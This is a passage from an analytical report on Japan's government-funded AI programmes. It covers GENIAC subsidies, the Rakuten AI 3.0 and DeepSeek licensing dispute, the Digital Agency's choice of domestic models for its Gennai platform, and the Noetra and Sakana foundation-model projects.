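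METI has also added strands for industrial data and robotics. In May 2026 it announced nine projects on preparing manufacturing and other industrial data for AI, and two on robot models, a category that includes self-driving vehicles, drones and ships. The robot projects can last up to three years, much longer than the periods for language models. By autumn, METI's overview listed 16 participants in the robot strand and 21 in another that builds datasets.

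GENIAC's contest, GENIAC-PRIZE, rewards the use of AI models rather than their training. METI's *GENIAC-PRIZE 2026 to be Launched as an AI Contest* (2026) lists prize money of up to 630 million yen, of which 600 million is for AI that eases the work of essential workers. The rest is for students who develop an open model for robots and other machines, and they can also receive computing worth up to 400 million yen.

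### What the supported models achieved

Preferred built its 100-billion-parameter model, PLaMo-100B, in the first cycle. For the second cycle, it aimed to beat PLaMo-100B on several Japanese tests, including Japanese MT-Bench, with a model less than a third of the size.

Stockmark, which sells search and research software to large companies, planned a 100-billion-parameter model in the second cycle that would read business documents with diagrams. It intended to pre-train it on about 2 trillion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and to match or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at reading such documents. There is a score for a test version, though only for conversation. When Rakuten (2025) unveiled its own model that December, it published these results on Japanese MT-Bench:

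| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | about 700 billion (about 40 billion active) | 8.88 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 8.67 |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese | 32 billion | 8.04 |
| PLaMo 2.1 Prime | undisclosed | 7.85 |
| Stockmark-2-100B (beta) | 100 billion | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B | 70 billion | 6.51 |

GPT-4o was the judge here, so it marked its own answers too, and the scores can't be set beside those that GPT-5.4 gave LLM-jp-4.

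In the table, ABEJA's model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored higher than Stockmark's with a third of the parameters. This weakens the case for training from scratch in Japan. However, a conversation test may not measure what Stockmark wanted its model to do, which was to read engineering drawings and proposals without inventing facts.

Results outside language are harder to assess. In the second cycle, SyntheticGestalt planned to train a drug-discovery model on the three-dimensional structures of up to 10 billion compounds and to reach the top three on every standard benchmark in its field. By the third cycle it had a working model, SG4D10B, and was extending it to show how a drug molecule binds to a protein, but its new outline gave no rankings. ONESTRUCTION, a construction software company, reported in its application for the fourth cycle that its specialised model for writing building-data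 specifications had worked where general models struggled, but NEDO published no scores with that claim.

### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek

Rakuten's project caused the programme's most public embarrassment. For the third cycle, the company planned a language model that could remember a customer's behaviour over a long time and recommend products accordingly. The model was to be built around "Factorization Memory", a technique for processing long texts efficiently. Rakuten intended to train it on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens of selected text and to publish the weights, but not the data or the training code.

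Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, describing it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). Neither this announcement nor the one in December mentioned Factorization Memory or named any model that Rakuten had built on. In December the company credited "the best models from the open source community", but in March it omitted the word "models" from that phrase.

Rakuten (2026) lists Rakuten AI 3.0 on its download page as having 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek V3, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has the same counts. Within a day of Rakuten's release, developers found DeepSeek V3's architecture named in the configuration file, according to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026). Both models also have 61 layers. King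 of Computer Media is a small technology site and its article is openly hostile to Rakuten, but Rakuten's own parameter counts support the main point. The description of a compressed version, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, also lists the architecture as DeepSeek V3's.

A configuration file specifies how a model's parameters are arranged, not where their values came from. LLM-jp's 8B model, for example, has a Llama architecture, but NII trained every parameter itself. By far the most likely explanation for Rakuten's model is that Rakuten further trained DeepSeek's own weights, because it had spoken of using open *models* and later acknowledged DeepSeek's copyright. The computation required does not rule out training DeepSeek's design from scratch, since 37 billion active parameters and 5 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as the LLM-jp 172B run. Anyone can test which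 is true by downloading both models and comparing their parameters, because two models trained from different random starting points have unrelated parameters, while a tuned copy normally stays close to the original.

DeepSeek V3 has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification as long as the original copyright notice stays in place. King of Computer Media reported that Rakuten first published its model under the Apache 2.0 licence without DeepSeek's notice, then added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after complaints. If the report is right, the omission broke the terms of the MIT licence, though it was easy to correct.

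Rakuten had made no public statement by the time of that report, and in July 2026 it still wrote on its website that it built its language models "internally". In December, before the discovery, METI's Takuya Watanabe had welcomed the model as a successful development of large-scale, efficient AI.

Critics objected that Rakuten had taken Japanese subsidies to tune a Chinese model, but GENIAC did not require every developer to train from scratch. NEDO had already accepted projects based on Llama and on Alibaba's video model, Wan 2.1. In June 2026, after the dispute, it selected projects by the security company Asilla and the online marketplace Mercari that openly named Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as their starting point.

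Rakuten stands out because it didn't name the model it had built on. Four of the six other Japanese models in its December comparison have Llama or Qwen in their names. Rakuten itself had named the French model Mistral-7B as the base of an earlier release, as a Japanese researcher quoted by King of Computer Media pointed out.

Rakuten's published tables leave out DeepSeek V3, so they don't show how much Rakuten's own training, and the public money behind it, improved on that model. Rakuten also reported that its model cut costs in trials by up to 90% compared with other companies' leading models, but running DeepSeek V3 unchanged on the same machines would probably have saved about as much.

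Japan's privacy regulator had warned that DeepSeek stores users' personal data on servers in China. That warning was about DeepSeek's own service and applies less to Rakuten's model, which Rakuten runs in its own isolated cloud. Downloaded weights do not send data back to their maker.

### Whether the support is spread too thinly

The argument against funding 70 projects is that none of them gets enough support to compete, and it applies best to the first cycle. Seven teams developed general-purpose Japanese language models at the same time, and the team with the largest model, NII, ran out of subsidised computing early. It had planned to train the model on 1.35 trillion tokens within GENIAC but got through less than a third of that. If METI had backed only two or three of the seven teams, it might have had a finished model of that size by the end of the summer.

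METI wants GENIAC to strengthen Japan's ability to develop AI and to bring the results into use, which means training people and finding customers. In the University of Tokyo's project, about 100 developers from companies, universities and elsewhere formed eight teams. Each team was to build its own model with 10 billion parameters before the best team went on to build one with 50 billion. Building eight small models is a poor way to get one good model, so the project makes sense only as a way to give those developers the experience that LLM-jp's group lacked at its start.

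Other developers have also begun to build on the resulting models, which they would not have had if METI had funded only finished products. In the third cycle, the medical software company Precision and its partners started from medical versions of LLM-jp's models, including the 172B. In the fourth, Spectee is tuning PLaMo on about ten years of its own data to detect disasters from social media posts.

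The criticism is weaker against the specialised projects. A model of 4 or 27 billion parameters for security cameras doesn't need as much computing power as a general chatbot. Asilla has 8 million recordings of unusual events, which pooled GPU time couldn't replace, and Mercari has records of more than 4 billion items. Large American and Chinese developers don't have these data, so small Japanese companies have a plausible advantage, even when they build on a foreign model.

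METI's overview of GENIAC lists participants, events and programmes but not sales or users, so it doesn't show whether the developers can turn their work into a business. METI could measure their results against their own plans. Precision aims to have 20,000 doctors using its system by fiscal 2030 and to earn 1.2 billion yen a year from it. Cierpa, which analyses company reports for investors, aims to halve the labour cost of checking them. Even if the developers succeed, METI would need to look at the applicants it rejected before crediting GENIAC, since companies as large as Rakuten and KDDI might well have trained their models without a subsidy.

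## Sovereign AI or American models: the government's trial and the Noetra project

GENIAC helps companies build models but doesn't require anyone to use them. In December 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs the government's shared computer systems, began looking for domestic models that civil servants could use alongside the American company Anthropic's Claude. The following June, NEDO picked a new company, Noetra, for a project worth up to 1 trillion yen to build foundation models for robots. Supporters justify both efforts by the need for sovereign AI, which a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign companies or governments.

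### The case for domestic models

Miho Tanabe of the Daiwa Institute of Research (2025) named four concerns that lead countries to pursue sovereign AI: control of data and national security, technological independence, the strength of domestic industry, and fit with local culture and society. A domestic model is more necessary for some of these than for others.

When digital minister Hisashi Matsumoto announced the search for models, he made the cultural argument that safe and trusted use of AI in government called for models that suited Japanese vocabulary and respected Japanese culture and values. This is plausible, especially for official documents, which have their own conventions. But the argument is largely about performance, so it would favour Claude if Claude turned out to write better official Japanese.

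Confidentiality depends more on where a model runs than on who trained it. The Digital Agency requires domestic models to run on the Government Cloud, a set of approved cloud services, so that staff can use them with restricted "confidentiality level 2" information. eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) reports that the agency's staff can already use such information on its AI platform, which offers Claude and Amazon's Nova. The government apparently accepts foreign models for this purpose. A Japanese-owned data centre may add some protection, but it could also run a downloaded American model.

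The argument about access is stronger. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026, says that Japan must not let other countries control the foundations of its AI. An American company can stop serving a closed model, and the US government might order it to. Nobody can take back weights that Japan has already downloaded, though the developer can withhold the next version. The risk of losing access is a good reason for Japan to keep people who know how to train models, but a weaker reason to prefer Japanese models for every task today.

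The Digital Agency also wants its purchases to give Japanese developers steady demand and to draw in private investment. These goals require Japanese suppliers, but the suppliers don't have to train models from scratch, since a company that adapts Llama also employs Japanese engineers.

### The case against

David Ha, chief executive of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, has called foundation models one of the fastest-depreciating assets in human history. *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026) reports that Ha told CNBC that Sakana had deliberately spent no money on training large foundation models when it started three years earlier. LLM-jp's 172B model supports his view, because a much cheaper model from the same group soon outperformed it.

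Another objection is that domestic models perform worse than American ones even in Japanese, where they ought to do best. In LLM-jp's own tests on Japanese MT-Bench, the group's best model finished almost a point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In Rakuten's comparison, the only Japanese model to beat GPT-4o, already an old model, was Rakuten's own, which is almost certainly a tuned version of DeepSeek's. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they had no reason to favor OpenAI. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so the gap to the newest models is probably wider.

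In its white paper, the ruling party rejects "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism" and calls complete self-sufficiency, from chips to applications, neither realistic nor strategic. It wants Japan to secure its independence in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and to use the world's best technology in other areas. It calls this "AI Sovereignty" and distinguishes it from "Sovereign AI", which it defines as owning a general-purpose model.

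The party wants to counter Japan's dependence on foreign chips by making other countries depend on Japan. By its figures, Japan has 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment and 78% of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. This gives Japan some bargaining power, but it would be awkward to use, because withholding photoresist would hurt the factories that make the GPUs Japan needs.

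The cabinet has since adopted similar language in its AI plan of July 2026, which calls for choosing and running AI without relying too heavily on particular companies or foundation models (quoted in the Digital Agency's slides for local governments, 2026). Under this policy, a domestic model can be worth having even if it is worse than Claude, as long as it is good enough to take over if Claude becomes unavailable.

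### What counts as domestic

The Digital Agency asked for models developed in Japan by Japanese companies or research institutes. Applicants had to justify calling their models domestic and state whether they had trained them from scratch or used another model. The agency's list of chosen models shows that either was acceptable. It includes Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, which the telecoms company KDDI and the AI company ELYZA built on Meta's Llama.

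Matsumoto seemed to have a stricter idea in mind when he praised PLaMo Translate, a translation model from Preferred Networks. He pointed out that it did not build on a foreign model and that the company had done everything from design to training in Japan. CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, a developer's survey, lists PLaMo and NTT's tsuzumi 2 as trained from scratch. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute, has also trained a model from scratch, with 208 billion parameters.

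Even these models have some foreign components. LLM-jp's catalogue of Japanese models lists PLaMo-100B under Llama's architecture and says it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, some of them from RefinedWeb, an English web corpus compiled in Abu Dhabi. The training run took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, and GENIAC helped pay for that computation. A company that adapts Llama needs computation only for the additional training.

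The Swallow team, which includes the laboratory that led Fugaku-LLM, takes the cheaper approach of adapting existing models. Two of its newer families, GPT-OSS Swallow and Qwen3 Swallow, start from open models by OpenAI and Alibaba. Those companies have already paid to develop general abilities, so the team can spend its own computing budget on improving the models' Japanese. But it cannot inspect the original training data, and it depends on foreign companies continuing to release good weights.

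The Digital Agency required applicants to explain how they kept pirated and illegally uploaded material out of their training data. It selected KDDI and ELYZA's model even though the companies could answer for the text they added but hardly for Meta's training data, which Meta has not fully disclosed.

A Llama-based model on a Japanese server is as good as PLaMo for confidentiality and uninterrupted service. But adapting Llama teaches a developer much less about building the next model without foreign help, because the developer skips the longest and most difficult part of the training. A ministry that wants a capable Japanese chatbot next year should probably choose an adapted model. METI has a better reason to pay for training from scratch, because it wants Japanese developers to be able to build their own models.

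### How the Digital Agency chose models for Gennai

Civil servants use Gennai (GENAI in official English), the government's AI platform, to draft and summarise documents, search past answers in parliament and look up laws. In February 2026 its chat function offered four models, according to the Digital Agency's overview (2026): Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite. PLaMo handled translation between Japanese and English. The agency opened Gennai to about 100,000 employees on 29 May and planned to reach about 180,000, eWEEK reported.

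The agency invited developers to offer domestic models from 2 December 2025 until the end of January. It set out the terms in the Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026). Small and specialised language models were eligible, but models that handled only images, sound or program code were not. Apart from running on the Government Cloud, developers had to:

- provide the model free of charge throughout fiscal 2026, although the agency was considering paying for the cloud infrastructure;
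- supply benchmark results that compared it with leading foreign models, and explain how they dealt with false answers, bias and harmful content;
- help adapt the model to the government's applications;
- let the agency publish part of the evaluation.

Providing models for free favours companies that can afford to wait for revenue. The agency plans to pay for good models only from fiscal 2027, and it asked applicants to state their likely prices in advance.

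Each applicant also took a 50-question test. The agency ran it online and revealed the questions only at the start, so developers could not tune their models to them. Officials watched the answers appear and collected them. One sample question asks for the main contents of the "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty" of 2018, which does not exist. A good model should point that out instead of inventing the treaty's articles. Another asks for the grammatical roles of the particles *wa* and *ga* in *zō wa hana ga nagai* ("elephants have long trunks"), a standard puzzle in Japanese linguistics because both particles can seem to mark a subject. Other questions cover administrative law, faulty reasoning, requests for illegal drugs, Japanese history, and official government positions.

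A test like this can identify a model that is plainly unfit for government work, but it is too small to rank the good ones. A model that answers 80% of such questions correctly in the long run could easily score between 70% and 90% on a set of 50. The agency also drew different questions for each company, so some sets may have been easier than others. Its account gives neither scores nor a pass mark.

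The agency announced its choices on 6 March 2026, and Customer Cloud (2026), one of the selected companies, listed all seven models. By May the agency had signed contracts with only five of the developers, according to the Digital Agency's outline of the rollout (2026), and SoftBank had replaced its model with a newer one. The outline gives no reason why the other two dropped out. The agency then chose three of the five for blind tests on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the Government Cloud.

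| Developer | Selected in March | Under contract in May | In the blind tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT Data | tsuzumi 2 | tsuzumi 2 | Yes |
| Fujitsu | Takane 32B | Takane 32B | Yes |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | PLaMo 2.0 Prime | Yes |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2 mini | Sarashina3 mini | No |
| NEC | cotomi v3 | cotomi v3 | No |
| KDDI and ELYZA | Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B | None | No |
| Customer Cloud | CC Gov-LLM | None | No |

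### What staff preferences can show

The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a trial in which employees of the agency and several ministries use the chat function, see unlabelled answers from different models in random order, and pick the one they prefer. The agency planned several rounds between September and November 2026, comparing the three domestic models with those already on Gennai. It promised a summary of the results for that winter, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

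Blind tests have advantages over a benchmark like Japanese MT-Bench. The judges are the people who will use the models, and they can ask about their own work. Hiding the models' names prevents national loyalty or Claude's reputation from affecting the choice. The trial therefore tests Matsumoto's claim about language fairly directly. If civil servants prefer Claude's Japanese, domestic developers will find it hard to argue that only their models can write for the Japanese state.

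As eWEEK pointed out, people's preferences cannot establish which model is most accurate or cheapest. An official who asks about an unfamiliar law may prefer a fluent answer with an invented clause to a cautious, correct one. People may also favour longer answers. To measure accuracy, the agency would need specialists to check a sample of answers against the law or the relevant documents.

The number of comparisons matters as well. If each choice is independent, the margin of error on a preference rate is roughly

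margin ≈ 1 ÷ √n

where n is the number of choices. With 400 choices, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so a result of 53% to 47% could be chance. Reducing it to 2 points takes 2,500 choices for each pair of models. Many choices by the same few people would count for less, because their tastes would dominate. The agency had not published the sample size or the mix of tasks when eWEEK reported on the plan in August.

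Nova Lite is one of Amazon's smaller, cheaper models, so beating it would mean much less than beating Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an average across all foreign models would hide this difference. Slow answers from SAKURA Cloud might also count against PLaMo even if its text was better, which would confuse the quality of the model with the speed of the machines it runs on.

Most importantly, the trial measures which answer is better, but to avoid dependence the government needs to know whether the domestic answer is good enough. PLaMo could lose 70% of its comparisons with Claude and still be a usable reserve, or win half of them and fail badly at the few legal questions that matter most. The agency says it will also assess reliability and cost, and those results should carry more weight in its purchases for fiscal 2027 than the preference rates.

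### Noetra's models for robots

The Noetra project is far larger. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded the company, and another 44 companies and organisations, mostly manufacturers, have invested. On 30 June 2026 Noetra and the national research institute AIST won NEDO's tender for a five-year project called FRONTia. METI has committed 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026 and up to 1 trillion yen (about $6 billion) in total. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that the additional money depends on progress. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, annual reviews will decide funding after the first two years.

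Noetra is to build multimodal foundation models, which handle several kinds of input, such as text, images, video and sound. Robots need these to recognise objects, follow spoken instructions and predict what will happen when they move something. A shared model would supply the general abilities, and companies would train it further for their own machines. Noetra plans a reasoning model in fiscal 2026, a model that handles all four kinds of input by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030.

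Preferred Networks, which is lending engineers to the project, argues that Japan can draw on its industrial data and manufacturing expertise. This is a better argument than the one for a Japanese chatbot, because American companies can collect Japanese web pages as easily as anyone but cannot download data on how a skilled worker moves in a Honda factory. Japan has not yet turned this data into an advantage. According to the ruling party's white paper, individual companies hold it separately and in different formats, and worries about privacy and trade secrets discourage sharing. Noetra's 44 outside investors could help if they contribute data as well as money.

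Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who previously worked on language models at SoftBank, told Reuters that the company was a last chance for Japan in the coming wave of AI (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). He has an obvious interest in that view, since his company depends on public money. Still, the white paper also describes China and the United States as moving quickly in robotics, while Japan's strengths are mainly in industrial robots and precision parts.

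Noetra's timetable will be difficult to meet. The company plans a computing centre with about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. Construction is due to start in April 2027, with operation by June 2028, according to Japan Industry News. Noetra's first model is due in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, so the company will have to train it elsewhere. It also intends to use Japanese computing providers. The ruling party wants the project to match the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, by 2027, although Noetra began full-scale research only in July 2026 and its computing centre may not be running by then.

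Noetra will also remain dependent on NVIDIA, an American supplier, although the project is meant to reduce reliance on foreign AI. Tom's Hardware estimates that the NVIDIA racks alone would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, or 31% to 44% of the maximum subsidy. The companies have not disclosed the actual price or how much of it public money will cover.

Owning the GPUs gives Japan more control than renting Claude. NVIDIA could refuse to sell the next generation, but the installed machines would keep working for years. NVIDIA (2026) says that Noetra's pre-trained weights will be broadly available to developers and companies in Japan, alongside NVIDIA's own open models for robots. This helps smaller Japanese companies and gives them NVIDIA's models as an alternative if Noetra's disappoints.

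### Sakana's cheaper attempt

Ha's company has now started to train a foundation model too. At a symposium in October, Sakana AI (2026) announced Sawara, a series of language models that it will pre-train itself. *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that development was due to begin in November. Sakana plans to release a small model in spring 2027 and a larger one later that year.

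This is less of a reversal than it seems. Ha told CNBC that training from scratch was becoming feasible, and he expects advances in AI to make it cheaper still. He says Japan's AI sovereignty depends on being able to pre-train models, adjust them to Japanese values, and combine them with the best foreign ones. Sakana already sells products that do the last two. According to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026), Namazu adapts open models from Meta and DeepSeek, while Fugu coordinates models from other laboratories.

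Sawara is aimed at some of the same customers as Noetra. Faisal, citing Ha's interview with TechCrunch, writes that Sakana wants Sawara to serve factories, government offices and defence, and to run on customers' own machines. But Sakana is starting with a small language model, and its last reported funding round raised $200 million for the whole company, about a thirtieth of what Noetra may receive. If models lose value as quickly as Ha believes, Sakana has less to lose on each one. Noetra can use its GPUs to train several later models, but it needs a much larger return to justify the cost.
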